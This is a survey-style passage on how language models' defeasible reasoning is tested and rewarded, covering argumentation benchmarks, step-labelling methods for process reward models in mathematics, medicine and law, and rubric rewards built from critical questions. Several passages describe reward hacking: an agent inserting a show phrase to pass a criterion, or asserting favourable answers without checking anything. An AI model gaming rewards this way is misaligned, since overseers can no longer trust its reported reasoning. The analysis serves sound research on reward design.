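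The researchers compared how accurate models were after answering "yes" when the next fact supported that answer and when it defeated it. They call the difference in accuracy a confirmation bias. In the problems about chains of rules, GPT-5.1 was 94 points less accurate after defeating facts, and gave the expected answer only 3.5 per cent of the time. The difference was 67 points for GPT-5-mini and for Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning, but under one point for Qwen3-32B with it.

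Some models recognised that a fact weakened the conclusion but did not change their answer as expected. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4 per cent of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the expected new answer in only 20.3 per cent of cases. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85.1 and 14.9 per cent. If this carried over to traces, a checker might approve step 1 and then write that the full disk weakens it.

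The answer key may explain part of the failure. Suppose the third fact above had been that the Kitylu is not cubic. This would be an undercutting defeater, not evidence that the Kitylu stacks badly, so "unknown" would be a sensible answer. But the program seems to treat a broken chain as defeating the conclusion, so it counts "no" as right and "unknown" as wrong. GPT-5-mini kept its first answer in only 2 per cent of the conversations in which the right answer changed, which is consistent with it often moving from "yes" to "unknown". However, Sadhu and colleagues report that several models did answer "yes" and then labelled the same fact as weakening the conclusion. Other models nearly always gave the expected answer, so the answer key is probably not the whole explanation.

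The order of the questions also mattered. Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled 97.0 per cent of the defeating facts when it first had to say whether the conclusion held, but only 26.4 per cent when it had to label the fact first.

A model should also keep its conclusion when a new fact is irrelevant. When given irrelevant facts about other branches of a class hierarchy, GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B wrongly changed their answers less than 1 per cent of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 36 per cent of the time. GPT-5.1's low rate doesn't by itself show that it recognises irrelevant facts, because a model that rarely revises its answers will also rarely revise them by mistake.

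### Working out which arguments survive

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding of these tests. Its problems use ASPIC+, a formal system of strict and defeasible rules that Prakken helped to develop. Each problem lists the premises, the rules, which statements conflict, and usually which rules or premises take priority. In a simple version of the build server case, one rule would be that if a test fails after an upgrade, the upgrade presumably broke it. Another would be that the first rule does not apply if the disk is full. Given an upgrade, a failed test and a full disk, the correct answer would be that the conclusion about the upgrade is not justified.

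In some of the twelve kinds of task, the model must analyze a problem, for example by working out the status of several claims, which claims would change status given a new fact, or exactly where the support for a claim fails. In others, it must change the problem, for example by adding an argument that defeats a given claim. A program builds all the arguments, works out which attacks succeed and computes the result, in most tasks using Dung's grounded extension. When a model proposes a change, the program applies it and checks whether it has the intended effect, so any working solution is accepted. A second, separately written program gave the same status as the first for every claim in the released problems.

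The fixed test has 1,440 problems at 15 levels, and a model gets credit for a problem only if its whole answer is right. The table shows some of the results, using each model's best setting.

| Model | All problems | Levels 1–5 | Levels 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 88.1% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9% | 76.7% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
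| Qwen3.5 27B | 39.3% | 58.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0% | 45.2% | 16.0% |

The test did not include Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models. More reasoning generally helped, unlike in the study of generics. For example, Gemma 4 31B's score rose from 14.4 to 27.3 per cent when it could reason first.

The task closest to checking a step is diagnosing a defeat, where the model must find where a claim's support fails and which arguments are responsible. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved only 57.5 per cent of these problems completely, but it scored 93.6 out of 100 with partial credit, so most of its wrong answers were nearly right. Someone investigating step 1 could still use a diagnosis that correctly named the full disk and missed a minor point, but an automatic checker that accepts or rejects a step would make a serious mistake if the one wrong detail was the step's status.

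The results also varied with the method for comparing arguments. Some problems require comparing two arguments by the last defeasible rules they use, and others by their weakest parts. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9 per cent of the first sort and 71.8 per cent of the second. The problems differed in other ways too, so the method may not explain the whole gap. But the choice of method can change which argument wins, and a real trace doesn't specify which one to use.

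### Does practice on formal problems carry over?

Because a program can mark the answers, developers can also use ArgGYM for training. Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on newly generated problems and rewarded it for correct answers, with partial credit on some tasks. After training, it solved 53.3 per cent of problems it had not seen, up from 20.4 per cent. Most of the gain was in tasks that ask for a change to the problem, where its success rate rose from 24.4 to 80.0 per cent. On the analysis tasks, which are more like checking, it rose only from 16.4 to 26.6 per cent. These results come from a single training run with one model.

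The skill carried over only slightly to tests in ordinary language. The model gained 1.1 and 1.4 points on two tests that state their rules and exceptions explicitly, though it had already scored above 92 per cent on both. On δ-NLI, where the model must judge whether new evidence strengthens or weakens an everyday inference, its score rose from 82.4 to 84.4 per cent, partly because more of its answers were readable. It did not improve on Belief-R, which tests whether a model withdraws an earlier conclusion when new evidence requires it, and it almost never withdrew one before or after training. Like GPT-5-mini in DERELAB, it was much better at recognising evidence against a conclusion than at withdrawing the conclusion.

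### What the formal problems leave out

Formal problems give the model information that a checker would have to find for itself. The ArgGYM version of the build server case includes a rule that a full disk makes the first rule inapplicable, so the model only has to work out the consequences. In the real case, the full disk may appear in the agent's log among thousands of other facts, with no indication that it is relevant to the test. The checker has to know that tests often write temporary files and can fail when there is no room for them. DERELAB uses invented words to make such knowledge useless, which isolates reasoning well but leaves out much of what a checker of traces needs.

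The problems also include the strength of each argument, for example that one expert is more reliable than another or that one rule takes priority. For step 2, a checker would instead have to decide how far a maintainer's word outweighs an anonymous bug report. The problems also don't test whether a model can judge if a rule was reasonable in the first place.

A high score on these tests therefore doesn't show that a model can check defeasible steps in a trace. A low score is more informative, because a model that mishandles a defeater when the problem spells out its effect is unlikely to do better when it must notice the defeater unaided. To test the abilities these tests leave out, researchers need realistic steps and a different source of right answers, usually people who know the subject, as in studies of judges of clinical reasoning.

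## How are reasoning steps labelled outside mathematics?

A process reward model learns from labelled steps, so its scores can only be as meaningful as those labels. In mathematics, a step is usually either right or wrong, and most problems have a known answer. Diagnoses and legal arguments are less clear-cut, so a labelling method that works for algebra may measure something other than good reasoning when applied to them.

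### People, continuations and judges

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists three common sources of step labels: human annotation, sampled continuations and automated judges.

Human annotators read each step and decide whether it is correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2024) released 800,000 such labels for solutions to mathematics problems. Labelling by hand is the most direct method, but it is expensive, especially if the annotators have to be doctors or lawyers.

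Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with a calculation. They define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To label a step, they give a language model, the completer, everything up to and including that step, and have it finish the solution N times. If the final answers are a₁ to a_N and the correct answer is a*, the label is

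y = (number of answers aⱼ equal to a*) / N.

The label can also be hard, meaning it is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer and 0 if none does. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step and trained their reward model on the hard labels. Rewards from the model raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent on a set of school-level mathematics problems.

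Researchers can also label steps in other subjects cheaply by using a language model to judge each one. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025), for example, uses 7,806 training traces on 500 law questions, with step labels from Llama-3.1-70B. A reward model trained on these labels learns to reproduce Llama's judgments of legal reasoning, which may differ from a lawyer's. Some projects combine methods, such as one described in the survey by Zheng and colleagues, where people provide labels only when the automatic signals are uncertain.

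### Why a lucky guess can score 8 out of 8

Suppose the answer key for the failed test names the full disk as the cause. One trace begins with step 1, which blames the upgrade because it happened just before the failure. Another begins with "the disk is probably full", although the agent has not looked at anything yet. Most continuations of the first trace will keep blaming the upgrade, and perhaps 1 in 8 will identify the full disk. All eight continuations of the second trace may give the right answer. The formula then labels step 1 as 0.125 and the guess as 1, although only step 1 had any evidence behind it.

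The hard version gives both steps a 1, but it would also give a 1 to "the moon was full, so the moon broke the test" if just one of the eight continuations still reached the correct answer.

The formula thus measures how useful a step is for reaching the answer, not how well the premises support it. The two often go together in mathematics, where a false step usually leads to a false answer. They can differ more easily in diagnosis, where a doctor may reason well from the early symptoms and still be wrong. Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) object in *Med-PRM* that continuation labels give a sound early step a low label if its continuations happen to miss the right diagnosis.

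The label also depends on the completer. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a completer can make its own mistakes after a correct step. It can also rescue a bad step by correcting it later. To avoid crediting such steps, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to check whether a successful continuation explicitly revised the step, and counts the continuation as a failure if it did. This makes sense for an arithmetic slip. But any continuation of step 1 that finds the real cause will probably withdraw step 1, so this rule would reduce that step's score from 1 out of 8 to zero.

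When only a few continuations are sampled, the label also depends on chance. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) notes that repeating the sampling could produce a different count. If a step leads to the right answer 10 per cent of the time, there is a 57 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁸) that at least one of eight continuations will reach it and give the step a hard label of 1. Otherwise the label will be 0.

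Finally, the method needs an answer key. Step 3, the decision to go back to version 4.1 tonight, may not have one, because nobody will see what would have happened otherwise. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) use neither answer keys nor human labels. They use the probabilities that a language model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" markers placed after each step. However, this relies on the model's existing ability to tell correct steps from incorrect ones, and they tested it on mathematics.

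One sensible approach is to label correctness and usefulness separately. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) gives each step two labels, a judge's verdict on whether it is correct and an estimate of how likely it is to lead to the right answer. A step could then count as a reasonable inference even if it rarely leads to the right answer.

Yun and colleagues label steps with a judge instead of continuations. The judge is given the question, the trace, relevant medical documents and the correct answer, and marks each step as right or wrong. They report that its labels agree better with physicians' labels than continuation labels do. But giving the judge the correct answer may introduce hindsight bias into its labels.

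### Labels that stop at the first error

Many labelling schemes record only where the first error occurs. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains that later steps inherit the error, which makes it unclear how to label them. It counts a step as an error if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. If a calculation wrongly gives 12 instead of 15, and the next step correctly doubles 12 to get 24, it is unclear whether that next step is correct. The paper therefore labels the whole trace up to each step, and counts it as wrong if it contains any error.

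Finding the first error takes fewer checks if a trace that has gone wrong stays wrong. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a binary search that relies on this condition. It checks a step near the middle of the trace and then continues in the earlier or later half. Five checks are enough to find the first error among 30 steps.

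Defeasible reasoning often breaks that assumption. Suppose the agent blames the upgrade in step 1, then a few steps later reads the server log, finds that the disk is full and withdraws its diagnosis. If an annotator marks step 1 as the first error, the withdrawal also counts as wrong or gets no label, although it may be the best step in the trace. Training on such labels would not teach a model to withdraw a bad diagnosis rather than build on it.

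*Beyond the First Error* (2025) offers a partial solution for mathematics. It labels a step incorrect if it builds on an earlier error, but correct if it fixes the error or starts a new approach without errors. The agent's withdrawal would now be labelled correct. Step 1 would still be labelled incorrect, because under these rules anything that needs correcting counts as a mistake. Defeasible steps also need a label for a conclusion that was reasonable when the agent reached it but that the agent later had good reason to drop.

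Using later steps to judge earlier ones can make this problem worse. Zheng and colleagues' survey describes a reward model that does this by also reading the trace from right to left. This could help it spot calculation errors, but it builds hindsight into the scores of defeasible steps.

### What physicians accept and judges miss

Medicine has the most developed step labels outside mathematics. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces UroReason, a dataset built from 40 real cases in children's urology. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, read each case, recommended the next clinical step and explained its reasoning. The researchers divided the explanations into 305 segments of about 40 words each. Two physicians, one senior and one junior, labelled 160 segments correct, 74 incorrect and 71 uncertain. The researchers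 then grouped the 145 incorrect and uncertain segments as problematic. They do not report how often the physicians agreed.

Eight language models judged each segment correct or incorrect. They accepted most of the good segments, but their specificity, the share of problematic segments they flagged, ranged from only 0.04 to 0.43. (The paper's introduction gives the upper limit as 0.41, but its results include a judge at 0.43.) The fallacy detectors in the previous section instead flagged too many good arguments, so a model's tendency to accept or reject seems to depend heavily on the task and the question.

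Kohli and colleagues suggest that judges do worse on clinical reasoning because plausible and correct statements are harder to tell apart there than in mathematics. Some of their results fit this explanation. GPT-5.4-mini flagged 86 per cent of the bad steps in a set of olympiad-level mathematics solutions but only 43 per cent of the problematic clinical segments. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged similar shares in both, 46 per cent in mathematics and 41 per cent in medicine.

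### Searching for a chain of support

Kohli and colleagues' alternative never asks a model whether a segment is correct. It asks only how strongly some earlier segments support a later one, and a program combines the answers:

1. The case description is the first segment. For each later segment, the program collects possible premises, which are single earlier segments or pairs of them.
2. A language model labels each link. *Entailment* means that the premises establish the segment, *implied* that they give it weaker support, *neutral* that they give too little, and *contradiction* that they conflict with it.
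3. The program drops any "implied" link whose nearest premise is three or more segments back, because distant links of this kind often reflect only a shared topic.
4. It searches backwards from each segment. A segment is *supported* if some set of premises supports it and every one of those premises is itself supported, all the way back to the case description.
5. A segment with no usable link is an *orphan*. One with links that never lead back to the case is *unsupported*.

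The "implied" label makes the method suitable for abduction. A model could label the link from the overnight upgrade to the failed test "implied" and the link from the moon to the test "neutral", so step 1 would pass and the moon argument would not. The program does not distinguish the links itself, so the result depends on how well the model labels them.

The next table compares some of the judges with the support-graph method. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it is low if either is low. The last column can be calculated from the first two and the numbers of good and problematic segments.

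| Checker | Good segments accepted | Problematic segments flagged | Balanced F1 | All verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge | 90% | 41% | 0.56 | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, judge | 82% | 43% | 0.57 | 64% |
| Gemma 4, judge | 99% | 23% | 0.37 | 63% |
| Gemma 4, support graph | 52% | 61% | 0.56 | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, judge | 95% | 21% | 0.34 | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, support graph | 53% | 64% | 0.58 | 58% |
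| Qwen3-30B, judge | 96% | 4% | 0.08 | 52% |
| Qwen3-30B, support graph | 59% | 51% | 0.55 | 55% |

The support graph raised balanced F1 for all four models tested, and its best score, 0.58, was slightly above the best judge's. But tossing a coin for each segment would score about 0.5. The method catches many more problematic segments largely because it rejects many more segments overall, including 41 to 48 per cent of those that the physicians approved. Gemma 4 was right more often as a plain judge than with the support graph. A hospital might accept the extra rejections if missing a bad recommendation were much worse than rereading a good one, but the method would produce poor training labels, because it would mark nearly half of the good steps as bad.

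Some of these false alarms may come from the distance rule. The case description is the first segment, so it cannot by itself give "implied" support to anything after the third. In one case, a patient's testicular pain had gone away, and the fifth segment was an inference that an emergency was unlikely, based on the mild pain and the absence of fever and other warning signs. The physicians approved this segment, but the method labelled it an orphan. Doctors also leave much background knowledge unstated, and a method that looks for support only within the explanation will miss it.

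The same case shows the effect of not checking facts. The explanation ended by advising against further imaging, which the physicians marked wrong because the patient needed a yearly ultrasound to track the size of the testis. The method also rejected the advice, but only because it rested on orphans. It would have accepted the same advice if the explanation had supported each step leading to it. Similarly, if a premise near the start is false, the method can still label everything after it "supported".

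Physicians were told to mark a segment uncertain if it was, among other things, vague, hedged, overconfident or only partly true, and every uncertain segment counted as problematic. This is reasonable if the aim is to find statements that a reader can trust without review, but a defeasible conclusion often needs a hedge. "The upgrade probably broke the test" is a better version of step 1 than "the upgrade broke the test", and a reward based on labels like these could teach a model to drop the "probably".

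Grouping incorrect and uncertain segments together as "problematic" also makes the judges' failures harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet flagged about 59 of the 145 problematic segments. If all of these were among the 74 that the physicians called incorrect, it caught about 80 per cent of the incorrect segments and flagged none of the uncertain ones. If they were spread evenly across both groups, it missed most of the incorrect segments.

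### Inserting the errors on purpose

Researchers can also get labels by inserting errors into good reasoning, so that they know in advance where each error is. *EviGen* (2026) uses a language model to insert five types of error into clinical explanations, then trains a checker on the results. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same method on a much larger scale in *MedPRMBench*, with 14 types of error, including altering a medical fact, removing a safety check, ignoring the patient's circumstances, dismissing alternative diagnoses and deleting a step that later ones need.

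One medical test set has 6,500 questions, each with one correct and one damaged reasoning trace, and 113,910 step labels. Steps after the first error are also labelled, and a damaged trace has 3.3 bad steps on average. In one damaged trace, the fifth step contains an invented blood test result, but the final diagnosis is still right. A continuation label would probably have scored that step highly, but this test set labels it as an error.

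A team of 86 physicians reviewed the labels. On a sample of 5,763 steps that physicians labelled twice, independently, κ was 0.69, which is good agreement by the standards of the studies in earlier sections, although the physicians were looking for errors that someone had deliberately inserted. The researchers adopted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and they dropped 1,600 of the 14,982 candidate questions because corrections did not get this support. The test may therefore lack many of the steps on which doctors and models disagree, where we most want to know whether a model can be trusted.

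The researchers tested 20 models as judges and also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on similar data.

| Model | Bad steps flagged | Good steps wrongly flagged | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, judge | 79.0% | 25.7% | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, judge | 82.5% | 30.9% | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 75.7% | 4.8% | 86.6 |

The trained model misses slightly more errors than the best judges but raises far fewer false alarms. If 5 per cent of steps were bad, as in the earlier example, about 45 per cent of its flags would be right, compared with 14 per cent of GPT-5.4's. Physician review of the training data contributed to this result. When the model was trained on unreviewed data, the share of errors it caught fell by 6.6 percentage points, and the share of correct traces with at least one false alarm rose from 2.1 to 5.6 per cent.

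The trained model is much better at detecting incorrect statements in a trace than omissions. It caught 97.5 per cent of the steps with altered numbers, but only 68.8 per cent of those with a missing safety check and 53.4 per cent of those with a missing prerequisite. Defeasible steps often fail because something is missing, as when the coding agent blamed the upgrade without checking the server. Adding traces with missing safety checks to the training data raised the share of these errors caught by 20 percentage points, compared with adding the same amount of other data.

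Inserted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the two may differ, and their model was trained on errors from the same process that produced the test. On two mathematics tests, without further training, it caught 53 and 25 per cent of the bad steps. The change of subject must explain some of this drop, so we can't infer from it how well the model would catch real mistakes made by a doctor or another model.

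### Letting the checker look things up

A judge can't check many medical claims just by rereading the trace. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a checker called Med-TIV that can search medical textbooks and research abstracts. It reads a trace, searches as many times as it needs to, then explains its verdict on the whole trace. Training required no step labels, because the checker was rewarded when its verdict matched the trace's label and its output had the right format.

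To test Med-TIV, the researchers had another model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer each question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, 32 times. A single answer was right 61.0 per cent of the time, and the most common of the 32 answers was right 66.4 per cent. Accuracy rose to 75.3 per cent when they took the most common answer from only the traces that Med-TIV accepted. For a stronger model, Qwen2.5-32B, this filtering added less than a percentage point to the accuracy of the most common answer.

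Search explains little of the improvement. In a separate comparison, a checker trained without search brought Qwen2.5-7B to 69.6 per cent, and one trained with search brought it to 70.5. Exam questions may understate the value of search, since they include the facts about the patient and mostly test textbook knowledge that a model may already have. The coding agent's checker would have to look up facts that no model could have learned in training, such as how full the disk was this morning.

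These results also don't show whether Med-TIV finds the right errors. The researchers measured how often it led to the correct exam answer, and a checker can lead to correct answers by recognising wrong ones, even if it marks the wrong step as the error. Zhang and colleagues note that their training gives no feedback on when to search or what to search for.

### Legal reasoning

Step labels in law are fewer and less developed than those in medicine, although law would be a natural test for critical questions because lawyers routinely argue from precedent, testimony and expert opinion. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025), human evaluators looked for errors in about 537 steps from 120 civil procedure traces written by four older models. *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026) has more annotation, but it covers whole answers rather than steps. Law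 students sorted the errors in 480 answers about Vietnamese law into nine categories, with a κ of 0.72.

Other legal projects give the reasoning a minor role or leave much of the assessment to models. Under the guidelines for long answers in *LegalRewardBench* (2026), annotators compare the reasoning behind two answers only if the answers themselves are about equally good. *LawThinker* (2026) checks each step of a legal agent's work. It looks up cited statutes in a database to establish whether they exist and what they say, then uses a language model to judge whether they are relevant to the facts, which is a defeasible judgment that no database can settle.

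The checks in *LegalReasoner* (2025) are closer to critical questions. When its checker finds an error, the system classifies it as one of eight types developed with help from legal experts, such as misapplying a legal principle or reasoning that does not fit the facts. To repair a mismatch with the facts, the system links the step to the case materials and checks whether the cited facts are relevant and sufficient, which are two of the three tests of cogency.

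Court judgments could serve as an answer key for labelling legal steps, but a less reliable one than mathematics has. The losing side may have argued well, and its steps would still get poor labels because they lead away from the judgment. If a higher court then reversed the decision, the same steps would get better labels.

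## Could critical questions supply a training reward?

No published study appears to have trained a language model on rewards built from Walton's schemes. The closest uses of the schemes do not involve training. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) asks a model the critical questions that fit its moral arguments and scores the replies to evaluate the model. Chang and Chang count answered questions in one part of the TRACE score, which they advise developers not to train on.

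Other researchers do train models to argue, but with different rewards. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026), a model writes arguments for and against a claim, a second model rates their strength, and a formal procedure turns the ratings into a verdict. The reward depends on whether the verdict matches the claim's true label. Like a label based on sampled continuations, this reward can give full credit to a poor argument that happens to support the correct verdict.

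### Critical questions in a prompt

Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024), in *Critical-Questions-of-Thought*, put critical questions into a model's instructions and left the model itself unchanged. They drew eight questions from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument, in which data support a claim through a warrant, the reason why the data bear on the claim. The questions include whether evidence or accepted facts support the premises, whether the connections between premises and conclusions are valid, and whether the conclusion is plausible. The list is the same for every argument, so nobody has to identify a scheme. The method has four stages:

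1. The model plans its reasoning as premises and conclusions, without giving an answer.
2. It answers the eight questions about its plan.
3. If at least seven answers are favourable, it continues. Otherwise it makes a new plan. After five failed rounds, five favourable answers are enough, and after ten rounds it continues regardless.
4. It follows the plan to write its answer.

The researchers tried this on 20 reasoning and 20 mathematics questions from MT-Bench, a general test of chat models. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10. Without any special instructions, the models averaged between 6.75 and 9.5. The table shows how many points critical questions added, compared with giving no special instructions and with telling the model to think step by step.

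| Model | Reasoning, against plain | Reasoning, against step by step | Mathematics, against plain | Mathematics, against step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.35 | +0.40 | +0.55 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | +0.15 | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +0.45 | +0.65 | +0.90 | +0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.35 | +0.90 | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| Nemotron 51B | +0.55 | −0.40 | +0.40 | +0.60 |

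Answers produced with critical questions scored higher in 18 of the 20 comparisons, but the margins are small. GPT-4o's improvement on the reasoning questions totals three points over 20 answers, and GPT-4o graded those answers itself. Planning also accounts for part of the effect. On the reasoning questions, a plan without critical questions raised Llama's score from 8.05 to 8.3, and the critical questions added only another 0.1. For Nemotron, the plan added 0.1 and the critical questions added 0.45.

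None of the test questions was about an everyday defeasible step. If the coding agent applied the eight questions to step 1, none of them would cover whether anything else had changed overnight. The agent would also answer from what it already believed, without opening the server log. Castagna and colleagues never saw the method produce a completely new reply. It made a model more likely to give a correct answer that it sometimes gave without the method.

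Those models date from 2024, and much of the later work has gone into training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The score often comes from a program that checks the final answer, which, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, requires tasks with known answers. For other tasks, researchers turned to checklists, known as rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) is an early example. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual formula for the reward:

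R = (w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

Here s_k is 1 if a judge finds that the response satisfies criterion k and 0 if not, and w_k is the weight of that criterion. Critical questions could be the criteria.

### Rewarding the stages of medical reasoning

Evidence-based medicine has its own version of critical questions. A doctor should ask a clear clinical question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient and assess the decision. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) turned these five stages into a reward for models that can search medical texts before they answer.

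The researchers designed 26 criteria with clinicians and had a language model apply them to 300 traces. They merged overlapping criteria, rewrote those that seldom applied and removed those that traces almost always or almost never met. A medical expert then edited the remaining 15. This pruning suits a reward, since a criterion that every trace meets cannot distinguish good traces from bad ones. But it could also remove a safety check that nearly every trace passes, even though a rare failure would matter greatly.

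The criteria for each step depend on what the model has just done:

| Situation | Criteria that apply |
|---|---|
| It is the first step | Ask |
| The model searches | Acquire |
| The last search returned something | Appraise and apply |
| The model gives its answer | Assess |

A step can fall under more than one row. A program can read all of this from the trace's format, which avoids the disagreements over schemes among human and model labels.

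A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, marks each criterion that applies as met (1) or unmet (0). Training then compares the step with others that the model took after seeing similar evidence, drawn from eight attempts at the same question. Each mark has the group's average for that criterion subtracted from it. If six of eight comparable steps meet a criterion, meeting it earns 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and missing it costs 0.75. If only two meet it, meeting it earns 0.75 and missing it costs 0.25. The sum of these centred marks is the step's process reward, r. A second comparison within the group gives the step's process advantage:

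Aᴾ = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage Aᴼ is calculated in the same way, from whether the final answer is right. Training uses Aᴼ + 0.05 × Aᴾ. Aᴾ has such a small weight that the process reward has little effect when some of the eight attempts are right and others are wrong. It matters most when all eight are right or all are wrong, because Aᴼ is then zero.

The next table gives average accuracy on seven medical tests for two small Qwen3 models.

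| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (search only) | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Reward for the final answer | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| The same, plus one process reward for the whole trace | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| The same, plus a process reward for each step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

Adding step rewards to the answer reward improved scores by an average of 5.8 points, while adding a single process reward for the whole trace barely improved them. Zhang and colleagues explain that a whole-trace reward credits or blames an early search for later steps that it did not determine. The advantage of step rewards shrank to 1.1 and 2.1 points when the models had first learned from a stronger model's correct traces. Models may therefore be able to learn some of what they learn from the criteria from good examples too.

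The researchers also removed one stage's criteria at a time. Removing the appraisal criteria lowered the smaller model's appraisal score by 9.35 points, and removing those for acquiring, applying or assessing lowered the corresponding score by more than eight points. These scores come from the same criteria as the reward, and the comparison does not include answer accuracy. It therefore shows that models learn the behaviour the reward describes, but not which behaviours lead to better answers.

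Some of the criteria are hard to satisfy with words alone. For example, any claim that cites a retrieved passage must match what the passage says. Others require only a certain kind of sentence. To pass the check on premature conclusions, a trace must name a tempting hypothesis and then reject it. A coding agent that looked at the disk first and found the fault at once would fail, while one that added "I first suspected the upgrade" for show would pass. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn to satisfy the criteria and still make unsupported claims.

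### Process rewards that did not help

Deduction is where we might most expect step rewards to work, because a program can check each step. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, trained three small models on two kinds of puzzle. In one, the model had to work out the price of a dish from a chain of comparisons with other dishes. In the other, it had to judge whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. In about half of the puzzles, a link was missing or altered, and the right response was to say that no answer followed.

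The researchers tried many process rewards, but none gave a useful learning signal for any of the models on either kind of puzzle. They divided traces into steps at sentence boundaries, line breaks or explicit markers, and rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately or in a weighted mixture. The scores came from a language model judge, a program that compared intermediate values with the correct ones, or measures of the model's uncertainty.

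They publish no figures for these attempts, so we can't tell how close any of them came. The attempts may have failed because the models were rarely right to begin with. Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved under 1 per cent of the price puzzles. Reinforcement learning on final answers taught all three models to reply "Unknown" every time, which is right for half the puzzles. When every answer in a group is wrong, all get the same score, so there is no better answer to reinforce. Adding a correct worked solution to each group raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 99.3 per cent, but the other two reached only 61 and 66 per cent. The medical models already answered 39 to 53 per cent of their questions correctly, so their groups usually contained a correct answer to reinforce.

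Liu and colleagues give a different reason. They found it extremely hard to design a suitable reward for each step, and any plausible one worked only for a particular kind of task. This is more troubling for Walton's schemes, which are supposed to apply to any subject. The survey of reward models by Liu, Xu and colleagues also finds the case for process rewards weaker in reinforcement learning than in choosing among finished answers, because noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

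De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) have come closest to rewarding good argument in general, in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model 156 moral dilemmas from four classic novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments, then compared them in pairs using a list of 15 aspects of argument quality. The arguments it preferred earned higher rewards. On arguments written by people, its clear preferences agreed with human ones 78.5 per cent of the time, so it was a reasonable judge of quality.

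Training made the model more decisive. On ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6 per cent of cases, down from 14.3. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent, and it accepted a user's framing of a problem more often. The reward had favoured words like "must" and "should" more than any other feature of style. A scheme-based judge that rewarded confident answers to critical questions could have the same effect on the coding agent.

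### A reward for step 2

Suppose we want to reward the coding agent for step 2, where it relies on the maintainer's statement that version 4.1 is stable. The obvious design sets the reward to the fraction of the six critical questions for expert opinion that have favourable answers in the agent's trace. The table shows this reward for four invented traces.

| What the agent does | Favourable answers | Reward |
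|---|---|---|
| Writes step 2 and nothing more | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| Adds six reassuring answers without checking anything | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| Looks up four of the answers and finds no problem | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Looks up the same four and finds a security warning | 3 of 6 | 0.5 |

The agent that checked nothing gets the highest reward, because it only has to assert a favourable answer to each question, for example that the maintainer tested 4.1 thoroughly. The agent that found the warning did the most valuable work but gets half as much reward.

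This happens partly because the agent answers the questions itself and the judge gets only the agent's text. We could let the judge answer them, but it has no information about whether the maintainer tested 4.1 either. If it answered "yes" too readily, as general-purpose models did in Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence's test, its mistakes would become part of the reward. A judge that flagged good appeals to experts as well as bad ones would train the agent to avoid relying on experts at all. A separate checker with access to the server and the internet could find the answers, but it would have to repeat much of the agent's work on every attempt.

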